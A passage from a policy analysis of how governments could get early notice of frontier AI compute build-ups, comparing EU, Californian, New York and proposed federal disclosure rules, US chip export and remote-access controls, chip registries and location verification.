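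Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with no revenue, which is about the cost of one training run at the threshold.

If a developer releases a model without notifying the Commission, outsiders can often estimate the training compute and complain. The Commission can demand documents about an unreleased model, but it first has to suspect that the model exists.

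### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute, but the developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started.

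Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their core duty, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, is to publish a company-wide plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A report on each new model is due by the time the public or a customer gets access to the model.

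A less prominent duty is the most useful one for early notice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Officials keep the summaries confidential. A summary could alert them to an unreleased model, but the law doesn't require it to include the training compute, the model's test scores or the number of agents running on it. If the developer concluded that the model was powerful but safe, a short, reassuring summary might satisfy the law.

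The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it. Renting the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs at least a hundred times as much.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and a similar revenue test. Large developers have had to register since November 2026, and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration gives the state the names of the developer and its main owners, but not a list of training runs. The names would help an official find out who is behind an unfamiliar company. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with severity. It adds that the Californian and New York laws bind only model developers. An earlier Californian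 bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on compute providers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the law adds annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. An auditor could check the records of a developer the state already knows about, but would have no reason to visit one that had never identified itself.

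| Law | Compute threshold | What the authority receives first | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold or will | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Names of the developer and its owners | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 |

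China's rules also begin at release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering certain services to the public. The measures expressly exclude research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

### The scheme that counted clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, dealt directly with accumulation. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s also had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence.

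In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The bureau had already tested its questions in a pilot survey. Every quarter, American companies would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s that they had or planned to have within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions about security, dangerous-capability test results and who held the model's weights. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies were large enough to report.

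Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100s running at peak speed. That many chips draw around 130 MW and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. When Commerce wrote the proposal, the largest known site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below the threshold. Colossus 2 now has eleven times the threshold capacity.

The two thresholds together covered more cases than either would have alone. A developer with 29,000 H100s would have been under the cluster threshold but would have had to report a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 150,000 H100s in one place would have had to report them even if it used them only for small experiments or research agents. But a developer could have avoided reporting by dispersing its chips across, for example, four sites with 77,000 H100s and just under 100 MW each, as long as no single run crossed the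 training threshold. The rule also applied only to people and companies under US jurisdiction, so ByteDance could have rented chips from a Malaysian provider without reporting anything.

A false cluster report would also have been easier to expose than a false total of training compute, because an official can visit an address and check for an undeclared building full of servers, while only the developer's records show how many FLOP went into a model. Wilful failure to comply with the Defense Production Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

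President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and Commerce never finalised the proposed rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. Critics had argued that Biden stretched a law about defence production to regulate a commercial technology, and a court might have agreed. A new scheme would be less open to that challenge if Congress passed it.

### The bills before Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in Congress that they consider serious. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but the bills differ in how early that regulator would receive information.

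The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released on 2 December, comes closest to regulating a build-up. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs to the development". Compute is the most obvious input, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on it without asking how much a company had. But the draft only permits such limits, so early notice would depend on CAISI's decision to impose them. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be July 2028. (Senator Mark Warner has separately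 proposed a SAFE AI Act of his own, about voluntary standards and testing, so references to the name need some care.)

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get a licence before releasing a covered model. The licensing authority would see every covered model that a company wanted to sell, but only after the company had acquired the chips, hired the staff and trained the model.

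The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Trahan has since put forward a revised version without him. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of three proposals and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much a disclosure rule's details matter.

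That text would cover a developer once it started training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to register. They would also have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, as in California. Registration would cover their company names, offices, contacts and owners, but not their chips or training runs.

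A company would have 90 days to register after it first qualified as large. If it already met both financial tests when it began its first 10²⁶ FLOP run, it could register as late as 90 days into the run. With 29,000 H100s, the run would take 100 days, so registration could come just ten days before the run finished. With a cluster the size of Colossus 2, the run would have finished almost three months before the registration deadline. A company that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, and one that breached the bill's other reporting duties could be fined up to $1 million a day.

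The July text also lets Commerce raise the thresholds but never lower them. Officials would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which is odd, because better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the same one-way power, so the restriction doesn't look like a drafting error.

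According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a bill Anthropic has circulated would require safety plans, risk testing, public reports on new models and incident reports to Commerce. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. If the government saw the pre-training assessments, it would learn of a planned run earlier than under any American law in force. Such a rule would also bind competitors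 that might be less cautious than Anthropic, so Amodei's support for it is not purely a sacrifice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has focused on AI that does AI research. Its October framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In an earlier blueprint, ARI asked for federal visibility into models that companies use internally. Such measures could reveal a laboratory that was expanding its research with agents instead of staff, which hiring records would not show. A milder bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let CAISI ask developers how much of their work AI completes without human review. But CAISI could ask only developers that take part in government testing, which would remain voluntary (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan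 House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*).

Any of these bills could change a lot before a vote. Lau and colleagues report that from January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

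### From chip purchase to release

The table sets the rules and proposals against the stages of a build-up.

| Stage | AI laws in force | The 2024 Commerce proposal | Federal proposals described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, land and power | None | None | None |
| Chips | None | Clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, including those planned within six months | SAFE: limits on inputs, if CAISI chose to set them |
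| Staff | None | None | None |
| Experiments | None | None, unless one run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | ARI: disclosure of how AI helps with research |
| Main run, planned | EU notice | Runs planned within six months | Amodei's outline: risk assessment before training |
| Main run, under way | EU notice | Quarterly report | FRONTIER (July text): registration within 90 days |
| Internal use | California: quarterly risk summary | Test results, if Commerce asked | SAFE: government tests first; FRONTIER (July text): quarterly risk summary |
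| Release | EU and California: documents on the model | None | MONITOR: licence |

The AI laws in force let a developer keep its build-up of compute and talent entirely confidential until it plans its main training run. The stages before that point take the longest and leave the most physical evidence. By the time a duty to disclose applies, a run on a very large cluster may be only days from completion.

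OpenAI's mathematics model shows how the timing works. This example assumes that the model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that OpenAI meant to sell it in Europe. Training began on 28 August 2026, so if OpenAI knew by then that the model would cross the European threshold, it had to notify the Commission by 11 September, three days after it announced the model's result on fluid motion. OpenAI began using the model on 1 September, so on a three-month cycle, California's first summary to mention it could have arrived as late as 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 went on sale. If the Commerce rule had been in force and OpenAI had planned the run by mid-July, a quarterly report at that time would have listed it about six weeks before it started.

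European officials probably planned for longer notice, since the notification period in Article 52 starts as soon as the developer knows a model will meet the threshold. A large run takes weeks to prepare, so a scrupulous developer might notify the Commission a month or more before training. But a developer that wanted to give less notice could delay its formal estimate until the last moment, and the Commission would struggle to prove what the developer knew and when.

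### Is training compute a good measure?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with capability well enough to serve as a first filter, though they don't claim that it measures danger. The filter picks out the models that deserve a closer look and spares thousands of small developers. Regulators should then test those models before deciding what precautions to require. Compute is practical for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, it's fairly easy to count, and reducing it usually makes the model worse.

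For early notice, the most important advantage of a compute threshold is that compute can be estimated in advance. A definition based on what a model can do may track the danger more closely, but nobody can apply it with confidence until there is a model to test. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to models that exhibit certain capabilities, however much compute went into them. Such a rule might be better for choosing which models to test, but officials would learn nothing from it while the developer was still gathering chips.

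Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to justify a fixed threshold. A threshold used only as a filter can work despite some uncertainty, but it still has to pick out the right projects. Training compute has several weaknesses as a filter for detecting a build-up.

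A compute threshold for a single model misses most research compute, because it counts only what goes into that model, and final training runs take only a small share of the total. A developer that ran 50,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times California's threshold. If it spread that compute evenly over 100 experiments, each would use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none would cross even the European threshold. The developer would have no frontier model at the end, but it might know how to build one and already own the chips to do it. The threshold also excludes most of the compute that research agents use.

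Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less meaningful. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and no threshold in these laws would apply. That is a serious problem for a law meant to keep dangerous abilities from careless people. It matters less for early notice of a capability jump, because a project trying to overtake the leading companies would probably still need well over 10²⁶ FLOP.

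Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. Chips get cheaper and training runs get larger, so more companies cross a fixed threshold every year, and officials may have to read reports about models that are no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would cut the number of reports, but it would also let a developer use almost 290,000 H100s for 100 days without reporting the run. A lower threshold with very short reports seems preferable to repetitive paperwork from a few very large companies, though it would require more small companies to report.

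The compute behind a model trained on another model's answers is harder to count. California's definition covers the original run and the developer's later modifications, and the July FRONTIER text uses nearly the same words. Neither mentions the compute used to build the model that supplied the answers. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of California's threshold. It might still be very capable if a much larger model had generated the best of its training data. The law would apply to the larger model if the same company had built it, but a company that copied a competitor's answers, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing, might never come under the law.

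Under the European guidelines, a company could also start from a model that anyone can download and add up to a third of the original training compute without taking on a provider's duties. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is as much compute as almost 10,000 H100s provide in 100 days.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly that a single model is the wrong thing to regulate, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. Ten thousand agents working together may achieve much more than one conversation with the same model would suggest, and the model's training compute would not reveal this.

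### Revenue and research spending

Legislators often add a revenue test to spare universities and small companies, but it works poorly for newcomers with rich backers. Safe Superintelligence, which has billions from investors but no product, could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP in California and still not count as a large developer. It would have to file a report with the state when it released the model and another if something went seriously wrong, but no quarterly summaries.

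*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the federal bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after the company's founder, Ilya Sutskever. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same flaw. The post says the FRONTIER Act fixes it because the lowest tier of duties has no revenue test. But the July text gives that tier the same two duties, to report at release and to report serious incidents. Registration and quarterly summaries apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The fix would therefore hold Safe Superintelligence accountable for a product but would not give the government earlier notice of it.

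Anthropic's June framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It could therefore cover a start-up with no sales and a huge budget. Most of the FRONTIER Act would not apply to that start-up, because the Act requires both revenue and spending.

Carnegie goes further and favours rules that apply to companies instead of models, with research and development spending as a possible trigger. This spending includes much of what training compute leaves out: experiments, failed runs, researchers' salaries and the chips that run research agents. It also builds up gradually, so a company could cross the threshold long before its main training run.

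How well a $1 billion threshold would work depends on the price of compute. A whole programme to produce one 10²⁶ FLOP model would need 35,000 to 83,000 H100s for a year. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs between about $460 million and $2.2 billion, before salaries. The threshold falls inside that range, so an efficient newcomer could stay below it. A $500 million threshold would be safer, though it would also cover some companies with large AI budgets and no plans to build frontier models. A rule could exclude most of those by covering only companies that train general-purpose models.

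A spending test could apply as soon as a developer buys chips. The July FRONTIER text counts money a developer has paid or owes for AI training, even if its accountants spread the cost over several years. A cluster big enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days costs about $1.5 billion, so one order could put a company over the spending limit. But the company would have no obligations under that bill until it started a large training run. If Congress dropped that condition for registration, the same definition could provide notice months earlier.

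Companies would argue about what counts as AI research. A cloud provider might classify chips as general infrastructure and later lend them to its own laboratory. Investors could buy a cluster through a separate company and rent it to the developer, so that only the rent counted as the developer's spending, although the FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates would cover some of these arrangements. Prices also differ between countries, and a state laboratory may get its chips and electricity without paying market prices.

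Tax authorities and auditors already check research spending at many companies, and an unexplained $1.5 billion is hard to keep out of the accounts. A spending report is therefore easier to verify than a FLOP total if the company keeps honest books. Spending reports would do little to expose a company that lied about its customers and bought chips through shell companies, or a government that did not intend to report.

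## Reports from chip sellers, cloud providers and power suppliers

A developer that reports nothing still has to buy from companies that keep records. If the law made those companies report too, an authority could compare their figures with the developer's, or notice a large customer that had never reported.

The AI chip supply chain is narrowest at the manufacturing stage. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the two. Anyone who wants Nvidia chips therefore depends on a few factories, however many shell companies they buy through. China is building a supply chain outside this group of companies, and foreign suppliers could report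 little about a state that made its own chips.

The few firms at the start of the chip supply chain know the least about who ends up using the chips. TSMC knows how many processors it makes for Nvidia but has no reason to know who will train models on them. A cloud provider knows who its customers are but not what they rent from other providers.

| Supplier | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
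|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips it made and who bought them first | Who has them after a resale, and who rents them |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | What they are training, and for whom |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, the floor space and the electricity use | The tenant's customers |
| Power company | The address, the load requested and the load used | What the machines are and who uses them |

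### Knowing the customer

A know-your-customer check requires a supplier to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer will do with the product. The idea comes from banks, which must identify the people behind an account before they accept money from it.

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer reserved and for how long, so it could report an upper limit on the customer's training compute without inspecting the customer's code. For example, 29,000 H100s could not perform more than about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days even at 100% utilisation, and about 10²⁶ is more likely. If a customer with that reservation told a regulator that it had trained nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator would have good reason to ask how it had used the chips. The customer might have used them to serve users or run experiments, but the provider often couldn't confirm this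 because its contract normally bars it from inspecting customers' work.

This check works only if the provider is independent of the developer. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so a report from the provider would be another report from the developer.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had 15 days to report that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked a year later, and it appears to have gone no further. It would not have covered American customers or foreign providers such as Aolani,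 the company that was to buy ByteDance's chips in Malaysia.

Until recently the department treated renting chips as outside its export rules. It reasoned that a cloud provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, according to old guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies based their compliance work on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

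### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, effective the same day. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) to companies covered by the rule. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes.

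Total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in US export rules, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 to about 750 H100s.

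That many chips fill fewer than 100 servers and draw about 1 MW. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and just under 10²⁵ in a year. ByteDance's planned order in Malaysia was more than 100 times as large, so the rule should easily cover a build-up of that kind.

The trigger limits computing speed, though, so a customer can still train a large model by taking longer. DeepSeek's V3 activates about 37 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Chinese company that rented just under 12,000,000 TPP could match that in four or five months without anyone needing a licence. At the same speed, a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years.

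Capacity counts towards the trigger whether it is at one site or spread across "linked data centres". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This covers a distributed training run better than the 2024 proposal on clusters, which counted each site separately. Capacity at unconnected sites, which are good enough for much research, is not combined in this way. A provider cannot add up what its customer rents from competitors, but an authority that collected every provider's records could.

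### How far down the chain the rule reaches

A customer may use compute for another company's benefit. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a supplier has reason to know that a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. For example, it would apply to a supplier that rented 2,000 H100s to a Singapore start-up and had reason to know that the start-up was training a model for a client in Shanghai.

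To discover this, suppliers must obtain information from the data centre about its checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This presumption is useful because a supplier normally gains by not asking awkward questions. It also gives a foreign data centre that wants more Nvidia chips a commercial reason to cooperate with a law it might otherwise ignore.

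The duty continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the licence requirement if the operator starts renting them to a restricted customer. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in advance that this can happen. Data centres that already serve such customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications should give the US government its first official list of large Chinese rentals abroad, though it will include only operators that chose to apply.

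There is an exception for chips used only to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The supplier must report the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks it made. The exception could be large for a company like ByteDance, since recommending videos is its main business and the same chips can train a language model. The supplier would have to know that its customer never switched the chips to other work. Katten also found that the exception contradicts the rule's preamble, under which operators of recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

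Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence whoever the customer is. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says officials see a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report naming the parties and their ultimate parents, due on the first business day of the month after the transaction.

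Those monthly reports are the only part of the rule that would reveal a build-up by an American company, though that isn't their purpose. If a US laboratory filled a building in Malaysia with 100,000 chips, Commerce would learn of it within weeks, but the laboratory could put the same chips in Ohio or Norway without a report. The rule exists to find Chinese customers, so a supplier questioning a customer above the trigger hopes to learn that it is an American developer.

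### Will it hold?

A court may have to decide whether Commerce has the power to do this. WilmerHale points out that the department had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Nvidia has said it will support legislation to authorise the new restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

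The department also claims that part of the prohibition dates from October 2023, when a rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. It now says this rule always covered data centres where such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly doubts this, because for years companies believed they could lawfully rent out time on the chips and the government acted as if they could. If a court accepted the department's reading, ByteDance's arrangement in Malaysia might have needed a licence from the start, in which case a build-up that everyone considered confidential but lawful would have been illegal.

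The department has invited companies that may have breached the older rule to disclose the breach voluntarily. Some probably will, because a company that depends on American chips has much to lose from being put on the Entity List. The bureau would have more trouble with companies that don't come forward. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, and the bureau now has to supervise customer checks at data centres in every country where advanced chips go.

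### Malaysia's declarations

Malaysia plans to make data centres themselves disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026. The Jakarta Post reports that the duty will apply only to chips under US export controls. A data centre that used only Huawei processors would therefore have no chips to declare. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

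Reports on chips and electricity are more useful together than separately. Suppose an operator declared 10,000 H100s, which draw about 13 MW, at a site that used 40 MW. The other 27 MW might power ordinary servers, Huawei chips, or 20,000 undeclared H100s. Officials couldn't tell which from these figures, but they would know which site to inspect.

The ministry still has no details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by the newspaper, said this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality. He added that colocation companies, which supply the building, power and cooling for their tenants' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. A tenant might be a cloud company with a hundred customers of its own, and one of those might be a reseller. A law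 that requires only colocation companies to disclose their customers will therefore reveal little more than the tenants' names.

Tan wanted a secure, confidential channel for the reports, which seems right because operators would have a strong reason to under-report if their customer lists were published. It would also help if Malaysia counted every AI chip and not just American ones, because a model trained on Huawei hardware is no less capable. But Johari's ministry is enforcing another country's export policy and has little reason of its own to count other chips.

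### A register of chips

In principle, chip makers could supply the most complete record. They can identify each advanced chip individually, so an authority could keep a registry of every chip's owner and location. Owners would report each resale, much as they do with cars.

Such a registry would be better for early notice than any export rule, because an authority could add up each owner's chips. A start-up that went from none to 29,000 chips in a quarter would stand out before it had trained anything, even if it had broken no law. The United States has no such registry. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the bureau had "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. The article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia in six months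 through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those were H100s, they could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in just over a month.

The accuracy required would be hard to achieve. Chips burn out, sit in warehouses, and drop out of company records during mergers. If such causes left even 1% of the world's stock unaccounted for, the gap would be 17 times the size of the cluster needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. The registry could still identify an owner who reported honestly, or whose supplier did, but it could not prove that no hidden cluster existed.

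A registry of chip owners also wouldn't identify the users of rented chips. It would have listed the chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia under Aolani, so it would need to be combined with cloud providers' customer records. It would also start without the existing stock of chips unless owners had to declare what they already hold.

Chip factories have had to check their customers more closely since the discovery that TSMC had made processors for Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for companies that make and package advanced chips. The November 2026 rule tightens them. Holland & Knight explains that a factory now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless their designer is on an approved list or meets conditions for authorisation, and that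 designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a set of allied countries can't meet those conditions. A Chinese designer like Sophgo, whose order matched Huawei's part, would have to pass that check before receiving any processors, but the check wouldn't stop a designer that follows the rules and whose chips later reach the wrong buyer.

### What a delay measurement proves

Chips move after the sale, so several proposals would have the chip itself help to confirm where it is. The most promising method, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, measures the delay of a signal. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

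A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the answer, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the landmark server that times a chip's responses is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, and at least 20 over real cables. If the response arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and cannot be in China. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai, or it could be close to the server on a congested network. A fast response is strong evidence that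 the chip is nearby, because an operator can delay a response but cannot speed it up. A slow response is only a reason to investigate further.

IAPS says this would be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The proof depends on the chip's secret key, and if someone copied the key, a different device could answer in the chip's place. Even a genuine answer locates only one chip. It doesn't establish who is using the chip or for what, which is the main objection in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. The article gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

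Smuggled chips would probably not respond to location checks at all. A missing response is ambiguous, because a chip that is broken or still in its box doesn't respond either. To notice that a response is missing, an authority also needs a registry of the chips that should respond. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that one body know the intended location of every chip and verify it, even if the chip changes hands several times. A trusted third party would run the servers. The report finds such a system affordable, though not trivially so, and expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends keeping physical inspections to follow up the leads.

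An authority can repeat the measurement every day, which is an advantage over inspection alone. If a registered chip responded on Monday but not on Tuesday, investigators would have a recent location and date to start from.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

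The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as signal-based location checks. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections only work if they are random or at very short notice, because otherwise the operator can move chips beforehand. Commerce could require random or short-notice inspections when it writes the detailed rules, but the bill would not oblige it to. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

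Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law. The March text covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips that never leave the United States or chips already abroad that don't move. The law could therefore expose some of a concealed build-up in China but would not expose a confidential one in Texas.

Accounts differed on whether the technology was ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill on the grounds that on-chip mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but that the company had put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking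 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, young cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software had previously been optional. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a small program on the customer's servers that collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. Nvidia combines this data with signal delays and other measurements to estimate where the machines are.

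Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, they would equal about 230,000 H100s in computing power, or half a percent of the world's stock. The requirement excludes American sites, the largest cloud companies and firms that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but according to TechRadar, the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses.

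Nvidia also has mixed interests, because it wants to satisfy Congress and the Commerce Department but also to sell chips. Its earlier no-sell list did not prevent $800 million of hardware from reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. A tracking system run by the seller is much better than none, but CSET's preference for an independent operator seems sensible.

### Electricity

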